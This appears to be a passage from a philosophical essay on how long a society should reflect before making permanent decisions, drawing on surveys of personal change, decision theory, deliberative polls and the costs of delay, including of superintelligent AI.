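He begins by arguing that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make similar small, local choices, and within a few decades these add up to broad changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. For example, nobody voted to build cities that are hard to live in without a car, but rebuilding those cities now would take generations. A society that wanted to avoid irreversible steps for centuries would therefore have to restrict much of daily life as well as spacecraft launches.

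Preventing all the ordinary changes that might become permanent would take something like a world government. Ord hoped that humanity could protect itself from extinction with the bare minimum of binding international rules. Hanson replies that preventing a few exceptional disasters, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, is far easier than preventing all these ordinary changes, which would need much stronger and more intrusive coordination than Ord had in mind.

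Hanson worries that people would come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group who held this view could prolong it, perhaps for ever.

In a discussion of Hanson's post on the EA Forum, one commenter said that a long reflection could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as people could reverse them in principle. Someone replied that if it doesn't matter how hard a change is to reverse, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. Another commenter noted that humans lived for tens of thousands of years with little technological change, so stagnation on this scale has happened before. That makes a long reflection look more feasible, but also makes Hanson's fear that people would settle into it more plausible.

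Hanson also accepted that society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time in order to think about especially important actions. A single short period of reflection with a narrow purpose is close to what he accepted.

### What short terms change

Hanson's argument about ordinary change would largely not apply to a one-year pause on launching settlers, since few habits become permanent in a year. It would apply to thirty such pauses in a row, because either the world would have changed around the pause for thirty years or the pause would have widened to prevent more of that change. Renewal would at least give people regular chances to notice which restrictions they no longer need.

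Short terms also postpone the need for a world government. If the leading country is six months ahead in AI, it can pause for one month and renew the pause four times without losing its lead. After that it needs its rivals to pause too, and they have to be able to check that it is still pausing. MacAskill's convention brings in the other countries from the start, but a temporary constitution for the whole world is already a kind of world government, even if its first term is short. If the officials who run it also decide whether to extend it, they are well placed to reach lock-in escape velocity. Ruth would be safer if the people voting on an extension did not depend on it for their jobs.

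Promising a short period may also fail to win over people who oppose a long one. OscarD, another commenter on Forethought's essay, expected people who want rapid technological progress to see a one-month pause as a slippery slope towards an indefinite one. They would have grounds to think so, since MacAskill's essay recommends the short pause partly because it could grow. OscarD didn't want to hide that, but thought it might make a coalition harder to build.

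Renewal helps prevent a reflection that never stops only if the reflection ends unless people vote to continue it. If it continues unless they vote to end it, and ending it takes near-unanimity, Hanson's small group of blockers can keep it going. Even when continuing requires a vote, the vote can become a formality. For more than four decades, American presidents renewed every year the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. By the fortieth renewal of Ruth's charter, many delegates will have lived under temporary charters all their lives, and they may vote for another out of habit.

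If those delegates sincerely want to go on, an anti-realist can't tell them that they are missing the truth. But she can ask whether they would still want this if they had seen the alternative, and whether they are keeping other people waiting. Ruth can also object that she wanted time to make a decision and never meant to found a society that had forgotten how to make one.

She could guard against it by making each extension harder to pass than the last. Suppose the first needs 50 per cent of the delegates, the second 55 per cent, the third 60 per cent and so on. The hundred delegates would then stop after six years instead of ten, and no reflection could go past its eleventh year unless everyone agreed. But this gives up part of the appeal of MacAskill's scheme, which was that people would choose the length using what they knew at the time. If the delegates learned something alarming about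 the animals in the sixth year, seventy of them might want to keep thinking but be blocked by a rule they had written in the first year, when they knew less.

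## What is known about how long people want to deliberate and grow

Nobody appears to have surveyed the public about how long they would want to reflect before making a permanent decision. Researchers have asked about related things, such as how much people expect to change, how much they dislike open questions and how long they want to live. The answers are indirect evidence and don't translate straightforwardly into a number of years.

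The closest evidence on this question comes from a survey Hobbhahn and Landgrebe ran through a 2022 research camp on AI safety. They asked about 1,000 Americans to rate seven ways of settling moral disagreements, including democracy, debate between experts and thinking for a long time. On average, people agreed that thinking for a long time leads to good social policy. They still agreed, though less strongly, when told to assume that a wiser future society had thought for a long time and reached the opposite of their own view. But Hobbhahn and Landgrebe report no length of time, so a respondent who pictured six months of thinking counts the same as one who pictured ten centuries.

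People also tend to agree with pleasant-sounding statements, and most respondents expected every method to bring society a little closer to their own opinions. Support was weaker in a second survey, which the researchers designed to undermine the first. Many Americans like the idea of society thinking for a long time, but *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports that support fell when, for example, the people deciding held moral or political beliefs opposed to the respondent's.

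More than 80 per cent of the respondents in the first survey thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a moral belief in the next ten years. If they are right, ten years of reflection might change few of their votes.

### Whether people foresee how much they will change

Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how much they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 people, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the study most relevant to reflection, 2,717 adults rated how important ten values, such as security and success, were to them. Some then rated the same values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories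 of 40-year-olds, since both groups were describing the same decade of life. The younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered. This gap was smaller among people over fifty, but still present.

They found similar gaps for personality and for preferences such as favourite foods and best friends. In a small experiment, people offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago. The first group may have been overpaying to indulge a taste they would lose. But Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the second group had information the first lacked, since they might have hated the band's later albums or already seen it play several times.

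Jarrett's main objection was that the researchers relied on people's memories instead of following them for ten years. The researchers had partly checked the accuracy of memories of personality, using data from 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between the two tests was 0.52. In the French sample, the figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, which suggests that people remembered past change accurately but predicted future change badly. The researchers didn't check memories of values in this way.

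The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which Berreby describes. Suppose Ruth knows that her attachment to tradition will shift by two points over ten years, but has no idea in which direction. Her best guess is that it will stay where it is, so she will predict no change and later report a change of two points, although she made no mistake. This objection doesn't apply to a follow-up in which 1,163 people said directly how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". They too expected less change than people ten years older remembered, though errors in memory could still explain the gap.

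In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed the same people over time. They asked 155 American students to predict their personality and values a year ahead, and 203 graduating students to do so four months ahead. Across all measures, including a knowledge quiz, actual change exceeded predicted change by an average of 0.72 standard deviations, a fairly large gap.

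Some of that gap is probably noise, because people answer the same question a little differently from one week to the next, which looks like change. Of the two personality questionnaires, the one people answered more consistently over two weeks was the only measure in the study that didn't show the general pattern. Noise doesn't explain as well why the students expected to improve more than they did, since it should push scores down about as often as up. In the first study, those whose personality scores fell over the year had predicted a rise. Ruth may likewise picture ten years of reflection making her wiser and overlook the chance that it will make her more credulous or less kind.

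Researchers also disagree about whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used data on 2,390 Americans surveyed three times, about nine years apart. It found that 36 per cent had predicted too little change, 38 per cent had been accurate and 26 per cent had predicted too much. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed data from the same survey and found that people had underestimated the change on average. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) got the same result when it ignored the direction of change. People had moved 0.97 points on an eleven-point scale and had predicted 0.82. These findings are compatible, because more people predicted too little change than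 too much, but neither group was a majority. A person could also be much happier at sixty and still think the same about animal farming.

The gap between remembered and predicted change may also depend on culture. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked students in Britain and Macau to rate their values now and either ten years ago or ten years ahead. The two groups predicted almost the same amount of change, 1.09 points for the British students and 1.10 for the Chinese, but the British students remembered changing by 1.61 points over the past decade and the Chinese students by only 1.18. Such a gap is weak evidence that people predict badly unless someone also measures how much they actually change.

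The most recent large study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics generally change between the ages of 15 and 90. They rated personality traits among the most stable. But survey data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that average levels of these traits change about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, which the 887 respondents had rated as less stable.

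One thing the surveys tracked, how important religion was to people, is close to a value. Counting all rises and falls over a lifetime, its average changed less than that of any of the other 31 measures the researchers compared. But an average can stay still while individuals change a great deal, because people who become religious can offset people who stop believing. The finding therefore offers only limited reassurance to a believer who fears losing his faith.

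People probably underestimate how much their values will change, but nobody has a good estimate of the size of the error. They may predict some kinds of change better than others. Most of Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's respondents said they had not changed their minds on most of the moral questions in the past ten years either. A person might hold the same view of abortion all her life while caring less about success and more about security each decade.

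### What this means for a guess like Ruth's

When Ruth guesses that ten years will be enough, she is thinking of the doubts she has at fifty. If she changes more than she expects, by fifty-five she will have doubts she could not have listed at the start. Her guess is therefore probably too short if she wants to decide well by the standards she will have when she votes.

Asking Ruth again later may not fix this. In the original studies, people in every age group underestimated how much they would change, so at each renewal vote she and the other delegates may feel that they have finished changing. They will know more about the charter by then, but may be no better at predicting their next change of mind.

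The same mistake has the opposite implication for a believer who wants to keep his faith. If he agrees to ten years of reflection because he expects to change little, he is taking a bigger risk than he realizes. He should want a shorter period than he first thought, or a kind of reflection less likely to change him.

Ruth can't use any of the studies to work out how many years to add, because they measure how far people move on rating scales, not how long people take to be ready for a decision.

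### Wanting the question closed

Some people find it much harder than others to leave a question open. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls this the need for cognitive closure, the desire for any definite answer rather than confusion and ambiguity. In 1994 he and Donna Webster published a 42-item questionnaire to measure it. People who score high tend to seize on an early answer and hold on to it.

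Circumstances also affect this need. In 1993 Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem had pairs of people discuss a legal case, some of them beside a noisy printer. The noise made people harder to persuade if they had enough information to form an opinion, and easier to persuade if they had little. The researchers thought the noise had made thinking unpleasant, so people wanted to reach an answer and keep it.

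We should therefore expect people to ask for less time when they are tired or rushed. If delegates must write a constitution within a month, in long sessions, many may say at the end that they have heard enough only because they are tired.

People with a strong need for closure have a real reason to want a short reflection, because open questions make them miserable. But their discomfort shows how unpleasant they find waiting, not how much reflection would satisfy their wish to choose well. The experiments also lasted hours at most. Nobody has shown that people who dislike an ambiguous legal case would also dislike leaving the rules for other planets undecided for thirty years, since they might hardly think about those rules.

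### How long people want to live

Ruth can only go on growing while she is alive, so surveys about desired lifespan seem relevant. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults how long they would like to live. The median answer was 90 years, and 56 per cent said they would not want medical treatment that let them live to at least 120. Taken at face value, these answers would give Ruth another forty years of growth and suggest that most people don't want centuries of it.

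But the usual answer of about 90 seems to be largely a judgment about how frail people expect to be beyond that age. In a 2017 study of American adults under 65, Catherine Bowen and Vegard Skirbekk found that people with gloomier expectations of old age were more likely to want to die at or before the average age. When a 2016 survey by Yotam Donner and colleagues asked respondents to assume they would have good physical and mental health, a clear majority wanted to live to 120 or longer.

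People can want to live to 200 without wanting to grow. A man might want another century of fishing with his brother and dislike the idea of coming to prefer something else. Another person might want to die at 85 and still hope that her descendants will keep rethinking what matters for a thousand years. To measure the wish to grow, a survey would have to ask whether people want the extra years in order to become different, and whether they would still want them if they were sure to stay the same.

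### Waiting for safe AI

Polls on advanced AI suggest that many people are willing to put off something important. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, about two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Sixty-four per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. About half of the respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, so many were considering a delay to something they thought was near.

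The institute campaigns for restrictions on such systems, and people give up nothing by answering a poll. Someone who tells a telephone pollster that she supports a delay might feel differently if it held up a treatment for her daughter. Still, the result hardly suggests that people want to go ahead as fast as possible.

However, it is not evidence that people want to reflect. If engineers proved tomorrow that a superhuman AI would do exactly what its owners intended, people who had feared an accident would have no further reason to wait, while those who wanted time to work out what to ask it for would have just as much reason as before, and perhaps more, because they would have to decide soon. Respondents who want a permanent ban aren't asking for time to think either, since many of them have already made up their minds.

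A poll could separate these reasons by asking people whether they would still want a delay if the technology were safe, and why. Without such a question, support for a pause shows that people will wait to avoid harm, but not how long they would wait to make better choices.

### Content with enough

Most people may not need much reflection because they can be content with less than the best. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, says that most people are "satisficers", who are content once their core needs and desires are met. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s for someone who stops searching after finding a good enough option. Arel gives no data for the claim, and uses it to argue that advanced AI could keep people satisfied while society gradually moves towards deeper reflection.

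Psychologists can measure people's tendency to satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough, but that doesn't tell us whether most people are satisficers. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a questionnaire that places people on a scale from satisficing to maximizing, which means searching for the best option. People are spread along the scale, so the proportion of satisficers depends on where one draws the line. The same person may also satisfice when buying a kettle and maximize when choosing a husband.

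A 2006 study by Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz gives some reason to be cautious about long searches. Students who scored high on maximizing found first jobs that paid about 20 per cent more than other students' jobs, but they were less satisfied with them. If delegates who search for the perfect charter are like these students, they might write a better one and feel worse about it. An anti-realist can't dismiss that feeling, but she also can't assume that the delegates care more about feeling satisfied than about what the charter does.

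If Arel is right that most people are content with enough, that would support a limited period of reflection for anyone who wants to decide well, because she could stop once she understood the charter well enough. But her standard might be very high when the decision is permanent, so even a satisficer might take a long time to reach her stopping point.

The claim has less effect on the length for someone who wants to grow. Ruth might be content with a little growth each year, such as one new friend or one changed opinion, and still want it every year for as long as she lives.

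Contentment could also mean that most people never wanted a period of reflection. An anti-realist who still favoured a long delay would then have to appeal to the minority who do want one, or to the interests of the people the decision affects.

### A survey that would separate the wishes

A useful survey would have to do more than ask whether people favour careful thought, since almost everyone will say yes. In a discussion of *The Long-Term Future*, a survey of attitudes that appeared on the EA Forum, commenters recommended making people choose between two statements instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. The survey should also tell respondents that they will stay healthy and that waiting will hurt nobody, so that their answers reflect what they want from reflection and not what they fear from delay. It might begin like this:

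> Your country will vote on rules for how settlers on other planets may treat people, animals and the places they find. Once the rules pass, nobody can ever change them. Until then, no settlers will leave, and nobody will suffer because of the wait. You will stay in good health for as long as it lasts.

The questions would follow, with the order of the answers to the last four varied at random:

1. How long would you want before you voted? *No time; a month; a year; ten years; fifty years; longer, but with an end; I would never want to vote; I don't know.*
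2. Suppose you could learn and fully understand, by tomorrow, every fact and argument you would have come across in that time. *I would be ready to vote within a month; I would still want most of the time I asked for.*
3. A sealed envelope contains the vote you would cast after all that time. *I would post it without opening it; I would read it and then make up my own mind; I would leave it closed and take the time.*
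4. Suppose the rules pass today and you are content with them. They leave you free to go on learning and changing what you care about. *I would have lost nothing I wanted; I would still mind that nobody could change the rules.*
5. Leaving the rules aside, how much longer would you want to go on changing what you care about? *I am happy as I am; about ten years; about fifty years; for as long as I live, however long that is; I don't know.*

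If Ruth mainly wants to decide well, she should be ready to vote within a month in the second question and read the envelope in the third. If she wants to defer to a wiser self, she should post the envelope unopened. If she wants to grow, she may choose a very long time in the fifth question, but her answer to the fourth would show whether that wish gives her any reason to keep the rules open. Many people would give mixed answers, so the survey should let them explain why in their own words.

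Half of the respondents should get a second version in which waiting does harm, such as delaying a medicine their families need by ten years. The researchers should then go back to the same people later. Someone who asked for a year could spend it thinking about the rules, then say whether she was ready to vote or wanted longer. If most people wanted longer, that would be much better evidence that they underestimate how much reflection they need than the finding about concert tickets.

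## Whether more deliberation brings less and less

Suppose the people in that survey spend a year thinking about the rules, and most of them then ask for longer. The case for a limited period is easiest to make if the tenth year is worth much less to them than the first, and the hundredth almost nothing. Decision theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, more thinking can't hurt, but not that its benefits shrink over time. Those conditions can also fail when reflection changes what a person values.

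### Why free information never hurts

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the person always chooses the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each is. The philosophers Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had reached similar results by 1931, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

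Suppose the charter must either allow or ban chicken farming, and Ruth thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the chickens would suffer badly. She rates allowing it at 10 if they wouldn't suffer and at −10 if they would, and she rates a ban at 0 either way. The expected value of allowing it is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so she would vote to allow it today.

Now someone offers her a free study that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Each cell below shows an option's value if the study gives a particular report, multiplied by the chance of that report.

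| | Report: no suffering | Report: suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow farming | 4.8 − 0.8 = 4 | 1.2 − 3.2 = −2 | 2 |
| Ban farming | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ruth votes without the study, she has to choose a whole row, and the better row is worth 2. If she waits for the study, she can choose the better cell in each column, which gives her 4 + 0 = 4.

The same reasoning holds for any number of options and reports. The best cell in each column is at least as good as the cell in the row Ruth would have chosen without the study, so the best cells add up to at least as much as the best row. The two totals are equal only if one row is best in every column, so that no report would give her a reason to change her vote. A study that was right only 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing to her, because even a report of suffering would leave the two options equally good.

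Ruth will do much of her reflecting without any new studies. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms shows that Good's result also covers learning by thought alone, as long as the person trusts the process. Ruth trusts it in his sense if finding out that she would end up 70 per cent sure of something would make her 70 per cent sure of it now.

Skyrms also points out that the proof assumes that investigating something doesn't change it. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and when it is needed he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. A believer who tests whether his faith could survive ten years of hostile argument may likewise destroy that faith by testing it.

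People may also distrust how they will respond to new information. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth imagines a woman who may bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Seeing the first toss would let her place a sensible bet worth a third of a dollar on average, but she might read too much into it and place a reckless bet that loses two dollars on average. If she thinks the chance of this is more than one in seven, she should expect to do better by not looking. Ruth might likewise avoid a brilliant speaker whose every statement is true, if she expects to conclude more than those statements support.

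### When reflection changes the values

In Ruth's table, the values of 10, −10 and 0 are the same before and after the study. Suppose instead that ten years of reflection might lead her to find meat vulgar and ban farming whatever the chickens felt. By her present values, a ban is worth 0. If the chance of this change is *q*, waiting is worth 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 2 whenever *q* is more than one half. She then has a reason to refuse the information, even though it is still free and accurate.

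The later Ruth would disagree, because the ban was an excellent result by her values. Good's proof compares options on one scale, but Ruth's earlier and later values give two. A realist can ask which scale is closer to the truth, while an anti-realist has to ask what Ruth now wants to happen if her values change. If she would endorse the change, she should count at least some of the later Ruth's satisfaction as a gain.

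*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the result to a less drastic change, in which people work out their values in more detail. It describes an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Ruth might notice that "allow farming" covers both small free-range flocks and battery cages. If she first rates the option at 2, and on reflection rates the flocks at 5 and the cages at −1, she can allow only the flocks and get 5 instead of 2.

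The theorem has two main conditions. Ruth's present rating of an option must equal the average rating she expects to give it after reflecting, and she must think it possible that the finer versions differ in value. If both hold, working out her values has positive expected value, and each further distinction that meets the conditions adds to that value. London and Mohseni exclude experiences that transform a person's preferences, so their result applies better to Ruth's wish to decide well than to her wish to grow.

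They also consider the case where each distinction takes effort. Here they assume that each new distinction is worth less than the last and that the gains shrink towards zero. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't imply it.

### Two possible curves

How fast the benefits of reflection shrink depends on what there is to find. Suppose voting today is worth 0.5 to Ruth, and voting without her current mistakes would be worth 1. Two simple formulas illustrate what her vote could be worth after *T* years of reflection, though nobody has fitted either to data.

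The saturating curve is 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e^(−0.1*T*)). It assumes Ruth starts with a fixed number of mistakes and corrects about a tenth of those remaining each year, so half are gone after seven years.

The logarithmic curve, 0.5 + 0.05 ln(1 + *T*), represents the case where new considerations keep arriving, but more and more slowly. Each time the period becomes ten times longer, Ruth gains roughly the same amount.

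| Years of reflection | Saturating curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.548 | 0.535 |
| 10 | 0.816 | 0.620 |
| 30 | 0.975 | 0.672 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.845 |

On the saturating curve, Ruth has 95 per cent of the possible benefit after thirty years, so the next 970 years add very little. On the logarithmic curve, the years from 100 to 1,000 add about as much as the years from 10 to 100. This curve has no ceiling, and it passes 1 after about 22,000 years because by then Ruth has found things that go beyond correcting the mistakes she started with.

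After one year, she could not easily tell which curve she was on, since she would have gained 0.048 on the saturating curve and 0.035 on the logarithmic one. The difference is clearer in the tenth year, which adds 0.019 on the saturating curve and only 0.005 on the logarithmic one. But if she sees her gains shrink as quickly as they do on the logarithmic curve, she may conclude that she has nearly finished, even though that curve goes on rising for thousands of years.

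Each further year of reflection adds less on both curves, so diminishing returns alone don't justify stopping after thirty years. Both curves also rest on the assumptions that reflection is most productive at the start, that it never makes the vote worse, and that Ruth judges the result by the same standards throughout.

### How fast opinions change

Nobody has measured how good people's decisions are after different amounts of reflection. The available evidence is about how much their opinions change, which is a rough substitute at best. Someone could change their mind every year and gain nothing, or keep the same view for ten years and come to understand it much better.

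Professional philosophers come closest to reflecting for a living. In the PhilPapers surveys, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked them thirty philosophical questions in 2009 and again in 2020. Among those who answered both times, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points relative to the alternatives. Support for moral realism rose from 54.9 to 56.4 per cent. Support for consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong, fell from 29.4 to 23.7 per cent. The largest shift was in the share who would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, which fell from 74.8 to 67.4 per cent.

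These are net figures, so philosophers who changed their minds in opposite directions cancel out. Many respondents had also been thinking about the questions for decades. If a typical one had reflected for twenty years by 2009, the next eleven years would add only 0.045 on the saturating curve and 0.021 on the logarithmic one. We would therefore expect small shifts on either curve, but we would also expect them if philosophers had become attached to the views they had published.

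A society's views can keep changing after its members' own views have stopped changing. In the philosophy departments that Bourget and Chalmers compared across two surveys, the share of respondents who thought aesthetic value subjective rose from 34.5 to 38.1 per cent, but among individuals who answered both surveys it fell from 39.8 to 36.2 per cent. Much of the difference seems to come from younger philosophers joining. Younger philosophers were also more likely to favour veganism, so Ruth's views on the chickens might stay the same for thirty years while her country's views change a lot.

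Members of the public can change their minds much faster than philosophers do. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer the same survey before and after reading balanced briefings, discussing an issue in small moderated groups and questioning experts. In 2019, 523 American voters took part in one over a long weekend in Texas. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. A year later, participants still voted differently from a control group.

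Some of these exercises also suggest that the benefits shrink quickly. At a deliberative poll in New Haven, participants' opinions moved much more on sharing tax revenue between towns, which few had thought about, than on expanding the local airport, which was a familiar dispute. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a jury of twelve citizens who spent four days considering a rough road through the Queensland rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were learning about the road than when they formally discussed it.

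The first few days of well-organized reflection can do a lot, especially for people who start with little information. Ruth should probably begin with the farm visits and the briefings. But a weekend can't show what a thirtieth year of reflection would add. A whole society also has no neutral moderators, and some of its members would spend the thirty years campaigning.

The history of slavery covers a long enough period, and it fits neither curve. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slave-owning in a sermon around 380. Few people in Christian Europe took up his argument for the next thirteen centuries. In 1688 a handful of Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery, but the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. In 1792 about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against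 the slave trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire from 1834. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888.

Opinion about slavery was making almost no progress in the year 1000, and an observer then might have concluded that people had finished thinking about it. Opinion also went backwards in places. Many slaveholding politicians of the founding generation in the United States had called slavery an evil, but by 1837 Senator John Calhoun was defending it as "a positive good".

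This is evidence about whole societies, which the surveys and juries can't provide, but much of what happened was not deliberation. Enslaved people rebelled, most successfully in Haiti, and the United States fought a civil war. The difficulty of the arguments doesn't explain the delay of thirteen centuries, because enslaved people already had objections to slavery and slaveholders had little reason to listen to them. A society might need far less time if it heard from everyone the charter would affect, and might learn very little in a thousand years if it left them out.

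### Why reflection may scatter

The two curves describe one person getting closer to what she would count as a good decision. Suppose a thousand people exactly like Ruth reflect separately for thirty years. Each may become more satisfied with her vote every year, even as their votes move further apart.

One possible cause is the order in which people meet the arguments. The 2020 PhilPapers survey included the trolley question and a variant in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 83.6 per cent of those who saw the trolley question first would divert the trolley, compared with 67.1 per cent of those who saw the footbridge question first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that order still influenced philosophers' answers when the researchers encouraged them to reflect before answering.

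Effects this large may be unusual. Bourget and Chalmers checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions in their survey and found only two with an effect strong enough that chance alone would produce about one such pair. An effect that lasts for the length of a questionnaire might also disappear after a year of going back and forth between the cases. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor suggests that it could instead get stronger if a person becomes more attached to her principles each time they fit with her other beliefs. If Ruth reads about animal minds first and builds a consistent view around them, she may later adjust the arguments for tradition to fit that view. If she reads the same books in the opposite order, she may instead adjust the arguments about animals to fit a view built around tradition.

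Reflection may also have several reasonable endpoints. If Ruth's values are under-defined, in Gloor's sense, more years of reflection will stop being useful to her once she understands the alternatives and only has to choose among them.

Values can also drift for no reason. Suppose Ruth's sympathy for animals moves up or down by one point each year, at random. Her typical distance from where she started grows with the square root of the time, so it is about ten points after a century and 32 after a thousand years. In the hundredth year, it grows by only about 0.05 points. An observer who tracked her distance from the start would see the change slowing down and might think she was approaching an answer, although her sympathy was still moving by one point each year.

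Other people expect reflection to converge. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* considers the possibility that any person or group with a good enough starting point and enough skill at moral reflection would reach roughly the same moral views. If so, it would matter much less who did the reflecting. The essay does not argue for this hypothesis, and it allows that social aliens might converge on a different morality from ours.

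A society could test the hypothesis by having several groups reflect separately and comparing their views every few years. If groups that heard the arguments in different orders came to agree more, Ruth could be more confident that her own view did not depend on the order of her reading. She would still have to check that the groups didn't all share the same mistake. If their views moved further apart, giving any one group another century probably wouldn't settle the matter. An anti-realist need not regret this if she would be content with any of the results. If she cares a great deal which one the charter adopts, she has to choose between them by some other means, such as a vote or a bargain.

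### Deliberating about how long to deliberate

To decide whether an eleventh year of reflection is worth having, Ruth has to estimate what it would add, which also takes thought. She might give herself a month to make the estimate. But perhaps she should first spend a day considering whether a month is right, and before that an hour considering whether to spend the day. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that in daily life people stop this regress at some finite point, and that the difficulty is to explain what makes it rational to stop.

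Infinitely many levels of reflection can take a finite amount of time. If each level takes a tenth as long as the one below it, a year of reflection and all the levels above it take 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … years, or about a year and forty days. Ruth would still need a reason to think a tenth was the right share.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, proposes a solution. He imagines a person who can either take $100 or accept a gamble that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so in a sense she has all the information she needs, but she can't tell by looking whether it is prime. She could also try to work out the answer on a calculator. If she isn't sure the calculator can do it, she could buy a book about methods of calculation. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which creates more options for resolving it.

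Lipman proves that if a theorist keeps adding options in this way, the list eventually becomes complete, meaning that it contains every available way of thinking about anything on it. In general, the theorist has to continue beyond an ordinary infinite sequence of steps. The person then chooses whatever on the list looks best to her. She doesn't have to work through the levels herself, because the theorist does that when building the model.

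Ruth is choosing among options that include voting now, reflecting for another year, and spending a month working out whether to reflect for another year. She doesn't have to answer a higher question before she chooses, and can vote when voting looks better to her than any other option, including more thought about whether to vote.

This makes it reasonable for her to stop without making her a good judge of when to stop. Lipman allows that a person's view of her options may be badly mistaken. The neighbour who was ready to vote in the first week also chose what looked best to him. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses the related puzzle that sensible deliberation can lead people to act irrationally. This is easier to accept if we judge the deliberation and the act separately. Ruth may have been right to stop after ten years and still have voted for a charter that her own values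 gave her reason to reject.

She can improve her estimate with little effort by keeping a diary. Each January she could write down how she would vote and why, and mark which of the past year's changes in her views she still thinks were improvements. If most of the improvements came in the first three years, and her friends' diaries show the same pattern, she has some evidence that an eleventh year would add little. But her diary reflects only the things she has read and the people she has met, so before relying on it she should ask whether there is anyone she has not yet listened to.

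## What waiting costs and when it pays to stop

Ruth might learn from her diary that another year of reflection would improve her vote by about 2 per cent. To decide whether to take the year, she also needs to know what would be lost by waiting and who would lose it.

### Deaths during the wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts about 170,000 deaths a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. He argues that superintelligent AI could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

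The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares them to a patient with heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 more years to live on average. If it goes well, they might have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, and so live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it immediately would therefore raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 per cent.

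They might do better still by waiting while researchers make it safer. Suppose a launch today had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and safety work cut that chance by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait would be about nine years. If the risk started at 20 per cent, the best wait would be about eight months, and at 5 per cent there would be no reason to wait.

The formula probably exaggerates the cost of short waits. It turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. The present rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive today will die much later in their lives. The formula also assumes that more time improves safety, not people's values, so Ruth can't use it to decide how long to reflect. But an anti-realist still has to take deaths during the wait seriously, because the wish to stay alive is one of the strongest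 and most common wishes people have.

Waiting also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old, ill or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people do. A ten-year wait might deprive an eighty-year-old of her only chance of a cure, with a healthy student losing very little.

### Galaxies out of reach

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for 100 trillion human lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

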